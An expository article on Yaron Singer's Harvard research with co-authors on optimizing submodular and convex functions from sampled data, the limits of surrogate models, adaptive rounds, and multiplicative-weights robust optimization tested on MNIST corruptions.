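# Yaron Singer's Harvard research on robust optimization and the limits of learning from data

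## Learning a function from data and then optimizing it

Yaron Singer is a computer scientist who works on algorithms and machine learning. *Prof. Yaron Singer* (Theory of Computation at Harvard) dates his faculty post from 2013 to 2022 and records a leave to build the company Robust Intelligence. *Yaron Singer granted tenure*, a notice from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), describes his research as a study of what algorithms can and cannot do when their input comes from data. His main co-authors on that subject were Eric Balkanski and Thibaut Horel at Harvard, Aviad Rubinstein at Berkeley and Avinatan Hassidim at Bar-Ilan University.

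Organisations often use records of past decisions and their results to fit a model that predicts the result of a decision. They check that the predictions are accurate, then take the decision with the best predicted result. Singer and colleagues proved that accurate predictions do not, in general, make that last step safe. They later worked on training models for the worst of several conditions.

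### Four billboards

The quantity that the organisation wants to make as large or as small as possible is its objective function. Take an advertiser who can pay for two of four billboards, A, B, C and D. The objective function gives, for each set of billboards, the number of people who pass at least one of them. Suppose the passers-by fall into five groups:

| Group | People | Billboards they pass |
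|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | B |
| 2 | 30,000 | A and B |
| 3 | 30,000 | A and C |
| 4 | 20,000 | C |
| 5 | 15,000 | D |

On its own, A reaches 60,000 people, B and C reach 50,000 each, and D reaches 15,000. But B adds only 20,000 people to A, because A already reaches group 2. A function of sets is submodular if an item never adds more to a larger set than it adds to a smaller set inside it. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, write this as f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ≤ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), for every set S inside T and every item i outside T. The billboard function is a coverage function, an especially simple kind of submodular function. In a coverage function, each item covers certain things, each thing has a weight, and the value of a set is the total weight of everything its items cover, with nothing counted twice. The billboard function is also monotone, meaning that an extra item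 never lowers the value.

With four billboards, the advertiser can check all six pairs and find that B and C together reach the most people, 100,000. With 1,000 billboards and money for 20, there are more than 10^41 possible choices. The greedy algorithm needs only about 20,000 lookups, because at each step it adds whichever billboard brings the largest gain. In the four-billboard example, it picks A first. B and C would then each add 20,000 people and D would add 15,000, so it picks B or C and reaches 80,000 people, 80% of the maximum.

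Greedy can never do much worse. Suppose the budget allows k items. Adding all k items of the best set to whatever greedy has chosen so far would close the whole gap to the best value, so by submodularity at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own. Greedy picks the item that adds the most, so each step closes at least that much. After k steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best value, which is 25% for two items and below 1/e, about 37%, for any number. Greedy therefore has an approximation factor, a guaranteed ratio to the best possible value, of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Hassidim and Singer (2016) note in *Submodular Optimization under Noise* that, by earlier work, no algorithm can guarantee more without exponentially many lookups.

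All of this assumes that the algorithm can look up the true value of any set it likes.

### When nobody can look up the value

The assumption fails in influence maximization, an application that recurs in much of this research. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos studied the problem in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2015), an expanded version of conference papers from 2003 and 2005. A company can give free samples of a product to k people in a social network and wants to choose them so that as many people as possible eventually adopt it. In one of their models, the independent cascade, each new adopter gets a single chance to convince each neighbour and succeeds with a probability specific to that link. Kempe and colleagues proved that the expected number of adopters is a monotone submodular function of the people chosen at the start. Greedy therefore achieves at least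 about 63% of the best possible value here too, less a small allowance because a computer has to estimate each set's value by simulation.

The simulation needs the probabilities, and companies rarely have them. Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan (2011), in *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization*, pointed out that most earlier work had made them up, for example by giving every link a probability of 1%. They estimated the probabilities from records of the film-rating site Flixster and the photo site Flickr, which show who rated a film or joined a group after a friend had done so. Then they used the greedy algorithm to choose 50 people under each set of probabilities. The choices based on made-up probabilities shared at most 6 of the 50 people with the choice based on data on Flixster, and none on Flickr.

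By 2015, the reasonable approach was to fit a surrogate, a stand-in for the unknown function, and optimize the surrogate. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) gives route planning as another example, in which one observes traffic, fits travel times to a road map, and computes the shortest path on the fitted map.

### What it means to learn such a function

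Learning theory defines precisely when a surrogate is good. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced, a learner sees random examples and must, with high probability, produce a rule that gives the right answer on most new examples from the same source. This suits yes-or-no questions, but requiring exact answers is too strict for functions with numerical values, such as the number of people reached. Balcan and Harvey therefore allowed answers within a tolerance and called the result probably mostly approximately correct (PMAC) learning.

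The set-up has an unknown function f and an unknown probability distribution D over sets of items. The learner receives a collection of sets, drawn independently from D, together with the value of f on each. The number of examples may grow only polynomially with the number of items. From these the learner must compute, in polynomial time, a surrogate g such that

Pr over the training sets [ Pr over a new S from D [ g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α·g(S) ] ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

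"Approximately" refers to the inner condition, that the true value lies between the prediction and α times the prediction. "Mostly" means that this holds for all but a fraction β of the sets drawn from D, and "probably" allows a chance γ that the training sets were so unrepresentative that the learner fails altogether. With α = 1, the definition reduces to PAC learning.

Many of the functions in question are learnable by this standard. *Learnability of Influence in Networks*, by Narasimhan, Parkes and Singer, showed that influence functions are PAC learnable under three common models, including the independent cascade. Coverage functions are PMAC learnable for any distribution, with α arbitrarily close to 1. Monotone submodular functions in general are much harder to learn. Balcan and Harvey proved that for some distributions α must grow roughly as the cube root of the number of items.

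Both definitions measure the surrogate's accuracy on sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data. This is the right test for forecasting, but an optimizer searches for an unusual set. Suppose the advertiser's records come from campaigns that each used 20 of the 1,000 billboards at random. If exactly one set of 20 is best, the chance that any given campaign used it is less than one in 10^41. A surrogate could be wrong about that set by any amount and still meet the PMAC definition for every β that matters in practice.

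### A surrogate that is close everywhere

Practitioners had some evidence that errors did little harm. Goyal and colleagues shifted each of their estimated probabilities at random by up to 20% in either direction, and on both sites the greedy algorithm still picked 44 of the 50 people it had picked before. He and Kempe (2015), in *Stability of Influence Maximization*, argued that such random noise is almost certain to look harmless. If each link's probability is off by an independent amount that averages zero, the overall chance that one person convinces another is unchanged. But real errors may be biased in one direction, for instance when part of a population under-reports how much it relies on other people's advice.

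Their example has two separate groups of n people, with everyone linked to everyone else in the same group and an estimated probability of 1/n on every link. When the true probability is slightly below 1/n, one person's influence reaches on the order of log n others at most, but when it is slightly above, the expected reach is a fixed share of the whole group. If the true probabilities are a little lower than estimated in one group and a little higher in the other, the estimates can't show which group to choose from, and choosing from the wrong one loses nearly all the possible reach. In He and Kempe's experiments, errors above 20% could significantly distort the best choice, and they consider errors of that size common.

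In the two-group example small errors in the probabilities cause large errors in the predicted reach. One might hope that a surrogate with accurate values, on every set and not merely on most, would be safe. Hassidim and Singer proved that it is not. Let f be a monotone submodular function on n items, and let g satisfy

(1 − ε)·f(S) ≤ g(S) ≤ (1 + ε)·f(S) for every set S.

An algorithm may look up g on any sets it chooses and must return at most k items for which f is high. For any fixed ε and c below 1/2, no algorithm that makes e^(n^c)/n lookups, even a randomized one, can achieve an approximation factor better than the order of n^(−1/2+c) with high probability. The errors are adversarial, meaning they can take any values inside the margin, including the most misleading ones. The theorem covers every polynomial-time algorithm that works by lookups, because e^(n^c)/n outgrows every polynomial,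 and it doesn't rely on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. For a million items and a very small c, the bound is near a thousandth of the best value, ignoring constants.

The surrogate contains enough information to find a near-optimal set. An algorithm that checked every set of k items and returned the one with the highest g would get at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best value, which is 82% when ε is 10%, but there are too many sets to check.

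Hassidim and Singer sketch an example in which greedy fails, put here in terms of billboards. At least 100 billboards stand in the same square and reach the same 9,000 people. Many others stand alone and reach 1,000 new people each. The advertiser can afford 100. The best choice is one billboard in the square and 99 elsewhere, which reach 108,000 people. The surrogate is exact except in two cases. It gives any set of billboards from the square a value slightly above 9,000, and it gives any such set plus one lone billboard 9,000 instead of the true 10,000. Neither error exceeds 10%. Greedy starts in the square, and from then on adding another billboard there always scores slightly higher than adding a lone one. It therefore spends the entire budget in the square and reaches 9,000 people.

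To rule out all other algorithms as well, Hassidim and Singer hide the valuable items. They place each item in a secret set X with probability n^(−1/2+c) and set k to n^(1/2+c), which is about the size of X. They then compare two functions. In the first, each item in X adds √n and other items add nothing, while in the second, every item adds n^c. Both functions also add the same large constant to the value of every non-empty set. A set chosen without knowledge of X contains roughly the same proportion of X's items as the whole collection does, so the two functions give it nearly the same value. On small sets, the constant makes differences due to chance relatively negligible. The surrogate equals the second function wherever that is within the margin of the first, which in practice includes every set an algorithm will evaluate. Those values depend only on the size of the set, so they reveal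 nothing about X. Yet under the first function X is worth about n^(1+c), while a set of k items chosen without knowledge of X is worth about n^(1/2+2c).

These are coverage functions, so restricting the problem to simple objectives does not help much. Hassidim and Singer give the reason in *Optimization for Approximate Submodularity* (2018): the surrogate's values are close to the true ones, but the gains from adding an item are not. In the billboard example, a 10% error on a total of 10,000 is as large as the gain from a lone billboard.

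*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024; first presented in 2016) shows that if the margin of error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n as n grows, no algorithm with polynomially many lookups can guarantee any constant share of the best value. Greedy recovers nearly its full 63% when the margin is a small fraction of 1/k. For a budget of 100 billboards, this means errors well under 1% on every set that greedy might examine, and few models fitted to human behaviour come close to that accuracy.

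The kind of error matters as much as its size. If the errors are random and independent across sets, Hassidim and Singer can get arbitrarily close to 1 − 1/e for budgets of three or more items, under mild conditions on the noise. The plain greedy algorithm still fails, so their algorithms judge an item by averaging the surrogate over many related sets, which largely cancels the errors. Hassidim and Singer can also allow errors on very similar sets to depend on one another. But if errors can depend on one another across all sets, the impossibility result applies again. A fitted model's errors are unlikely to be independent, since all its predictions come from the same estimated parameters.

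A more promising approach is to keep the surrogate submodular, which the theorem does not require, for example by fitting a coverage function to coverage data. Greedy then works as usual on the surrogate, and if the surrogate's values are within 10% of the true values on every set, the set greedy picks is worth at least 52% of the true best. But PMAC learning guarantees accuracy only on most sets that resemble the training data, not on every set. For coverage functions, Balkanski and colleagues proved that no method of choosing a set from such data, with or without a surrogate, can guarantee a constant share of the best value.

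## Why accurate prediction can fail to give good decisions, 2015 to 2018

Balkanski and colleagues called the problem of choosing a near-best set from such data "optimization from samples". They posted their work in 2015, presented it at the theory conference STOC in 2017 and published it in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2022.

### The definition and the theorem

The data are the same as in PMAC learning: polynomially many sets from a distribution D, with the value of an unknown function f on each. The function comes from a known class, such as the coverage functions. Instead of a surrogate, the algorithm must return a set S of at most k of the n items. The class is ρ-optimizable from samples over D if some algorithm achieves, for every f in the class,

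Pr over the samples [ E[f(S)] ≥ ρ · (highest f(T) over all sets T of at most k items) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ρ is the approximation factor, δ is a constant below 1, and E averages over any random choices the algorithm makes. The algorithm doesn't have to run in polynomial time.

The definition fixes the distribution D in advance because no algorithm could succeed on every distribution. For example, an algorithm can't learn anything from a distribution that always returns the empty set. An impossibility result is therefore most informative when it holds for every D, including the one most helpful to the algorithm.

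The algorithm's choice is compared with the best of all permitted sets, including those that never appear in the data. Matching the best permitted set in the data is trivial, since the algorithm can return the most valuable one it has seen. An advertiser hopes to do better than its best past campaign. Billboards B and C may be the best pair even if no campaign ever used them together.

The theorem of Balkanski and colleagues rules out every constant ρ above zero for coverage functions, whatever the distribution D, even though these functions are easy to learn and greedy does well on them with lookups. It even rules out a factor of n^(−1/5+ε) for every ε > 0. With a million items, n^(−1/5) is about 6%.

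The functions behind that bound cover exponentially many things, which is unrealistic. For coverage functions over polynomially many things, Balkanski and colleagues rule out factors better than 2^(−Ω(√log n)), where Ω hides a constant. This factor also falls to zero as n grows, though more slowly than any power of n. The result holds even if the algorithm is given the list of things each item covers and is missing only the things' weights.

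### How the proof works

Balkanski and colleagues randomly divide the items into r groups of k items each and a much larger remainder of masking items. One group is good and the others are bad. They then build a family of coverage functions that differ only in which group is good, a fact that is hidden. Since k is also the budget, the best choice is to take the whole good group.

The values must not reveal the good group when a sample contains only a few items from each. To arrange this, Balkanski and colleagues combine simple coverage functions of the form C_p(y) = p·(1 − (1 − 1/p)^y), where y is the number of items taken from a group. Each of these rises at first and then levels off at p. Solving a system of linear equations gives weights for which a good group and a bad group have equal values up to some chosen number of items. For two items, the recipe with p = 1 and p = 2 makes y items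 worth y + 1 in a good group and 4·(1 − 1/2^y) in a bad one:

| Items taken from the group | Value if the group is good | Value if the group is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 11 | just under 4 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 4 |

In the full proof, the values agree as long as a set contains at most log log n items from each group. Each group has about n^(2/5) items, so a set of up to roughly n^(3/5) items contains only about one item from each group on average, and almost never more than log log n.

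The masking items hide the good group in larger samples, which would otherwise expose it. Balkanski and colleagues divide everything that the groups cover into n^(3/5) equal slices, and each masking item covers one slice chosen at random. A sample with more than about n^(3/5) items almost certainly includes enough masking items to cover all the slices, so it has the maximum value regardless of what else is in it. But k masking items cover only a tiny fraction of the slices, so they are a poor choice when only k items can be selected.

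An algorithm may be able to learn from such data which items belong together in a group, but not which group is good, because almost every sample would have had the same value if a different group had been the good one. The chance that a given sample helps identify the good group is smaller than 1/n^c for every constant c, so polynomially many samples aren't enough. More computing time doesn't help either, because the information isn't in the data. Prediction is still easy, since a surrogate that treats all the groups alike is right on nearly every set drawn from D.

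Suppose there are ten groups of 10,000 items, with the values in the table, and a budget of 10,000. The good group is worth 10,001. An algorithm that picks a whole group at random gets 10,001 one time in ten and 4 otherwise, or about 1,004 on average. If it instead takes 1,000 items from every group, it gets 1,001 from the good group and 4 from each of the other nine, or 1,037. Either way it captures about a tenth of the best value. In the proof, the number of groups grows almost as fast as n^(1/5), so this share shrinks accordingly.

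### Functions that samples can optimize

For monotone submodular functions in general, the best possible approximation factor is about n^(−1/4), or 3% for a million items. Balkanski and colleagues proved that no distribution allows a noticeably better exponent, and they reached this factor, up to logarithmic terms, with a distribution that mixes sets of k items with sets of about √n items. Their algorithm estimates each item's contribution by comparing the average value of samples with and without it, rather than by fitting a surrogate. It sorts the items into bins by this estimate, then returns either the best sample of k items or k random items from a random bin.

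Such estimates work much better when items overlap little. The curvature c of a submodular function is the largest share of an item's stand-alone value that can be lost when other items are already in the set. It is 0 when values add up. In the four-billboard example it is 1, because A adds nobody once the advertiser has B and C. If D includes each item independently, choosing the k items with the highest estimated contributions gives an approximation factor of nearly (1 − c)².

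In *The Power of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2016) improved this guarantee to (1 − c)/(1 + c − c²) for samples drawn uniformly from the permitted sets, and showed that no algorithm can do better. At c = 0.5, the guarantee rises from 25% to 40% of the best value. At c = 1, it is zero, consistent with the impossibility theorem.

In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NIPS, one reviewer of *The Power of Optimization from Samples* (2016) remarked that functions with bounded curvature are generally considered "very easy", so the contribution lies in finding the exact constant. Another asked whether there was a real dataset to test the method on, since all the experiments were simulations. An advertiser would also have to know the curvature before relying on the guarantee, and a single billboard that others can make redundant is enough to raise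 the curvature to 1.

The greedy algorithm performs well on a surrogate function whose errors are tiny on every set, but Balkanski and colleagues showed that good optimization doesn't always require such accuracy. When the value of a set is the value of its best item, samples are enough to find the best set, though not to recover the function.

### Minimization is no easier

Optimizing from samples can be hard even for functions that, unlike coverage functions, are easy to optimize with lookups. Balkanski and Singer (2017) showed this for convex functions in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*. A convex function is bowl-shaped, and an algorithm with lookups can find its minimum to any desired precision. But the number of samples needed for a useful approximation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for classes of convex functions that are PAC learnable.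 They also obtained strong lower bounds for two better-behaved classes, strongly convex functions and functions whose slope is limited. For some other classes and distributions, a polynomial number of samples is enough.

For convex functions on the n-dimensional unit cube with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm with polynomially many samples can guarantee a value closer than about 1/2 to the minimum. Choosing the centre of the cube achieves that without any data. The centre lies halfway between the minimum point and the point opposite it, where the value is at most 1, so by convexity the value at the centre exceeds the minimum by at most 1/2.

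The same figure appears for submodular functions, which algorithms with lookups can minimize exactly in polynomial time. Balkanski and Singer's *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (2017) gives a simple example for samples drawn uniformly from all sets. Out of a million items, a hidden set of 1,000 is good. A set S has value 1/2 + |S|/(2n), where n is the total number of items, unless S contains all the good items, in which case its value is the number of its other items divided by 2n. The set containing only the good items, and all of them, therefore has the minimum value, 0.

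A uniformly random set contains all 1,000 good items with a probability below one in 10^300, so the surrogate 1/2 + |S|/(2n) is exactly right on practically every observed set. Its minimum is the empty set, whose true value is 1/2. To extend the result to all distributions, Balkanski and Singer again add masking items and give an efficient method for learning the resulting functions. No algorithm can guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2, which is also the error from choosing the empty set or the set of all items with equal probability.

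### Choosing among sampled candidates

These theorems establish that for every distribution and every algorithm, the algorithm fails on some function in the class. They don't establish how often such functions come up in practice, and the ones in the proofs are artificial. A reviewer on NIPS's page for *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples* (2017) called the practical usefulness of the negative result "a bit questionable".

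Singer's group addressed the objection a year later in *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions* (Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues, 2018). They attributed the impossibility to the fact that the algorithm gets its information from sampled sets, while its result is compared with every possible set. They proposed a more modest goal, distributional optimization from samples. After training, the algorithm sees m new sets drawn from D, without their values, and must pick one worth at least 1/α of the best among them, with probability at least 1 − ε over the draw. They proved that this is possible for a class of functions exactly when the class is PMAC learnable, with essentially the same α.

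One direction has a short proof. Suppose the surrogate g satisfies g(S) ≤ f(S) ≤ α·g(S) on all m candidates, and the algorithm picks the candidate A with the highest g. If B is the candidate with the highest true value, then f(A) ≥ g(A) ≥ g(B) ≥ f(B)/α, so A's true value is at least 1/α of B's. The bounds must hold on all m candidates at once, so to keep the risk of failure to ε, the surrogate may violate them on only about ε/m of the sets drawn from D. For 100 candidates and a 5% risk, that is one set in 2,000.

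Conversely, a method for choosing between sets can be used to predict a set's value. The method compares the new set with each of several training sets that were set aside and whose values are known. The prediction is the highest value among the training sets it rejects in favor of the new set, scaled down slightly to allow for mistakes. With enough comparison sets, at least one of those it rejects will almost always have a value similar to the new set's.

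This equivalence does not contradict the earlier theorem. As m grows, the modest goal approaches the original one and requires more training data. For an advertiser choosing 20 of 1,000 billboards, no feasible number of random candidates is likely to include the best set. But many decisions are choices from a short list that someone else has drawn up.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested such a case on Twitter, where the task was to identify early which hashtag would spread furthest. Their data covered a month and included 612,355 users, 226,488 hashtags and 1,687,704 shares. They focused on the 11,815 users who had shared at least 20 hashtags and on 4,155 hashtags that at least one of these users had shared. For each hashtag, the input was the set of its first 5 to 15 active users, and the value was the number of people who eventually shared it. They trained on 90% of the hashtags and had each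 method choose from among 100 to 500 of the rest.

Their method fitted a form of coverage function that counts early users and the people likely to retweet them. It optimized the choice directly instead of the accuracy of the predictions. It clearly beat the four alternatives: extrapolating each hashtag's growth, linear regression, a PMAC learner and adding up estimated contributions. Its choices improved steadily as the number of candidates grew, while most of the alternatives stayed level or got worse. Because Twitter users had put together all the candidate sets, the experiment gives no evidence about designing a new set of people to start a trend.

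### New lookups in a few rounds

Another response is to let the algorithm collect more data. Balkanski and Singer attribute the impossibility to the data being collected without regard to earlier results. The greedy algorithm instead uses the results so far to choose its lookups at each of k steps. In *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function* (2018), they studied how many of these steps, or rounds, are necessary when each can include polynomially many lookups in parallel.

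Their algorithm needs on the order of log n rounds and comes arbitrarily close to one third of the best value for any monotone submodular function. It builds up a solution while keeping a pool of remaining items. In each round it draws random sets from the pool and looks up what they would add to the solution. If they add a lot on average, it puts the best of them into the solution. Otherwise it discards every item whose average contribution is low. Each discarding round shrinks the pool by at least a constant factor, so there can't be many such rounds.

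The number of rounds cannot be reduced much further, because with fewer than about log n / (12 log log n) rounds, no algorithm can guarantee even a 1/log n share of the best value. More generally, ignoring logarithmic terms, an algorithm can guarantee no more than about n^(−1/(2r+2)) of the best value after r rounds. This limit is n^(−1/4) for one round, the same exponent as for fixed samples, n^(−1/6) for two rounds, and n^(−1/8) for three.

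Later algorithms come arbitrarily close to greedy's 63%, or 1 − 1/e, still in about log n rounds. *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization*, by Li, Liu and Vondrák, proves that the number of rounds needed becomes polynomial as the factor approaches 1 − 1/e. Short of that limit, a company that can run trial campaigns in successive batches could therefore make up for information missing from its records with a modest number of batches. The algorithms' guarantee assumes that every trial reveals the true value of the set it tests.

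### More informative records

Sometimes the records show which people each campaign reached, not only how many. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*. They count everyone equally, which rules out hard examples that depend on unknown weights. Their algorithm estimates each billboard's audience as the people reached by every campaign that used it. This group includes the billboard's whole audience and perhaps some others. The algorithm solves the coverage problem with these estimates, then tosses a coin to decide whether to return the solution or one of the past campaigns.

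The coin toss compensates for people wrongly credited to a billboard. Someone who never passes a billboard but is reached by every past campaign that used it is very likely someone whom almost any campaign reaches. A random past campaign therefore covers the people whom the solution may miss. One of the two options must be worth at least half of what they cover together, so the average guarantee is half the usual one, or about 32% in polynomial time.

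A constant-factor approximation requires three conditions: every recorded campaign is within the budget, every billboard appears reasonably often, and the use of one billboard does not make the use of others more likely. Chen and colleagues proved that none of the three can be dropped. The last condition may be the hardest to meet in real records, since advertisers often buy billboards in packages.

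Data about individual items can also be enough to choose a good set. In *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) study problems in which the value of a set depends on an unknown average for each item, such as the chance that a customer buys a product on a recommended list. The algorithm uses records of outcomes for individual items. It replaces each average with a cautious estimate, which is lower when there are fewer observations, and passes these estimates to an ordinary optimizer. The result can fall short of what that optimizer could guarantee with the true averages, but the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records.

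The method works only if the records include the items in the best set often enough. They need not include the best set, or even any permitted set. Liu and colleagues also apply the method to influence maximization. There they use records of which people adopted, and make assumptions about how often each person was among those who started a cascade. In the construction by Balkanski and colleagues, by contrast, only the total for each sampled set is visible, and a single item from the good group looks just like one from a bad group.

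Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, return to the case where only totals are available. They show that the surrogate needs to be accurate only on the sets that the optimizer evaluates while it runs on the surrogate. For greedy with a budget of 100 and a submodular objective, their formula guarantees 58% of the best value if the errors on those sets are at most 0.1%, 31% if they are at most 1%, and only 4% if they are at most 10%. They prove similar results for local search and, with accurate slopes instead of accurate values, for gradient descent on convex functions.

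Accuracy on the sets along the optimizer's path is a much weaker requirement than accuracy on every set, but the theorem of Balkanski and colleagues implies that no learner can meet it for all coverage functions with errors small enough to guarantee a constant-factor approximation. The requirement is also hard to check, because the sets on the path are often unlike any in the data. Qian and colleagues used the idea to design a practical method that trains a generative model on plausible sequences of improving solutions. It had the best average rank, 3.1, among 25 methods on five tasks from Design-Bench, a standard benchmark for optimizing from a fixed dataset. Their theorems cover greedy algorithms, local search and gradient descent but not this method, so the evidence for it is experimental.

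## Training a model for the worst of several conditions, 2017

*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017) studies problems with several possible objective functions. An algorithm can evaluate all of them, but nobody knows which one will matter. In optimization from samples, by contrast, there is a single objective function and the algorithm cannot look it up. Singer wrote the paper with Robert Chen, also at Harvard, and Brendan Lucier and Vasilis Syrgkanis at Microsoft Research. Its main example is a character-recognition program whose input images may have patterned backgrounds, distorted shapes or noisy pixels.

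### The target

Suppose there are m conditions. For each condition i, a loss function L_i gives the loss L_i(x) of any solution x, on a scale from 0 to 1. A solution can be a trained model or a set of billboards. Its worst-case loss is the largest of its m losses, and robust optimization looks for the solution with the smallest worst-case loss:

τ = min over x of max over i of L_i(x).

Minimizing each loss separately doesn't solve this problem. Suppose only two models are available, each good under one condition:

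| | Loss under condition 1 | Loss under condition 2 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A or B, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Here τ is 0.9, but someone who tosses a coin before each use has an expected loss of 0.5 under either condition. The coin toss improves only the average loss, since each use still has a loss of 0.1 or 0.9.

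### The algorithm

The loss functions need not be convex, so even minimizing one of them may be possible only approximately. Chen and colleagues therefore assume an approximate oracle. Given weights for the m conditions that add up to 1, it returns a solution whose weighted average loss is at most α times the smallest possible. α is at least 1, and it equals 1 for an exact oracle. For a neural network, the oracle is ordinary training on mixed data, where a condition with a weight of 40% supplies 40% of the training images.

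The algorithm runs for T rounds and starts with equal weights. In each round, the oracle returns a model for the current weights. The algorithm measures the model's loss under every condition, multiplies each condition's weight by exp(η × loss), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The step size η is √(log m / 2T). This rule, known as multiplicative weights, gives more weight to conditions with high loss, so the next model trains on more data from them. The algorithm outputs all T models, each with an equal chance of being used.

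In the two-model example with 50 rounds, the oracle may return either model first, say A. The weight of condition 2 then rises to about 52%, which makes B the better choice. Once the oracle returns B, both conditions have the same total loss and the weights return to 50%. The algorithm keeps alternating between A and B, so its output is the even mix.

The proof treats the rounds as a zero-sum game between a learner, who chooses models to make the weighted loss small, and an adversary, who chooses weights to make it large. Some solution has a worst-case loss of τ. Its weighted loss is at most τ for any weights, because an average cannot exceed the largest value. The oracle's model therefore has a weighted loss of at most ατ in every round.

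Multiplicative weights also has a known guarantee for the adversary. Averaged over the T rounds, the weighted loss falls short of what the adversary could have achieved by putting all the weight on the single worst condition throughout, but by no more than √(2 log m / T). Together these facts imply that under every condition, the average loss of the T models is at most

ατ + √(2 log m / T).

With four conditions and 50 rounds, the added term is about 0.24, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,100 rounds. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of conditions, so 1,000 conditions would need about 5,500 rounds. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound of α(1 + η)τ + log m / (ηT) for any η, which is better when τ is small. With η = 0.1 and four conditions, about 280 rounds reduce the added term to 0.05, while the main term grows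 by 10%.

All of this also holds if τ is the smallest worst-case loss that any random mix of solutions can achieve. In the two-model example, the benchmark for the algorithm is therefore 0.5 rather than 0.9.

### From a mix to one solution

Users often do not want a random mix of solutions, but Chen and colleagues proved that finding a single solution with a comparable guarantee is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle.

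One of their proofs can be put in terms of billboards. Each condition counts only the people reached in its own neighbourhood, and the advertiser wants k billboards that together reach someone in every neighbourhood. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues add k decoy billboards for each neighbourhood, which reach many people there and nobody elsewhere. Whatever the weights, the oracle's best choice is then the k decoys in the neighbourhood with the largest weight. This makes the oracle's task trivial but leaves the robust problem as hard as before. With this oracle, the algorithm would choose one neighbourhood's decoys at random. Every neighbourhood would do well on average, but any one choice would reach nobody in the others.

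In prediction problems, the T models can be combined into one ensemble that averages their predictions, provided the loss is a convex function of the prediction. Cross-entropy and squared error meet this condition, but the plain error rate does not. The loss does not have to be convex in the network's weights. Convexity in the prediction ensures that the ensemble's loss is never higher than the models' average loss, so the guarantee for the mix also holds for the ensemble. For example, suppose one network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Under cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

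Sets of billboards cannot be averaged in this way. When each condition has its own monotone submodular function, any weighted sum of them is also monotone and submodular, so greedy selection serves as an oracle with an approximation factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The algorithm then returns a random mix of sets whose expected value under every condition is close to 63% of the best achievable worst-case value. An advertiser who needs a single set can take the union of the sets in the mix, but it may be far over budget. If there are ten conditions, the best worst-case value is half the maximum, and the guarantee is 43% of that best value, the bound allows the union to be up to 460 times the budget.

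### Tests on digits and social networks

Chen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They drew up four sets of four conditions, and each set included the original images. The other conditions were:

- Background: a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- Shrink: a 25% reduction in width, in height or in both.
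- Pixel: random noise on every pixel, drawn from one of three ranges.
- Mixed: one corruption from each of the other sets.

The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units and trained for 500 steps on batches of 100 images. Chen and colleagues applied the weights in two ways. In the Hybrid Method, each training image receives one corruption, drawn at random according to the weights. In the Composite Method, every image passes through the network under all four conditions, and training minimizes the weighted sum of the four losses.

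There were three baselines. One trained every network on a single corruption, another switched to a different corruption each round, and a third used the Hybrid Method with the weights fixed at 25% each. Chen and colleagues report these worst-case losses after 50 rounds, averaged over ten runs:

| | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
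| Switching each round | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Fixed equal weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Hybrid Method | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Composite Method | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite Method, ensemble | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

These are cross-entropy losses, not error rates. A network that gave every digit a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.30, and the loss for a confident wrong answer has no upper limit. Each row except the last shows the average loss of the 50 separate networks under the condition where that average is highest.

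Most of the improvement over training on a single corruption comes from mixing the data. Comparing the Hybrid Method with fixed equal weights is the fairest test of the changing weights, since the two are otherwise the same. Changing the weights reduces the loss substantially for backgrounds, from 2.06 to 1.38, but negligibly for pixel noise, from 1.30 to 1.29. The Composite Method's further advantage may come partly from using four times as many corrupted images in each training step. Averaging the predictions produces the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues give ensemble losses only for the Composite Method. An ensemble of networks trained with equal weights might also have improved a great deal.

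The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because it assumes losses between 0 and 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. A larger step size than the one from the theory gave lower losses after the same number of rounds, because the weights stabilized sooner.

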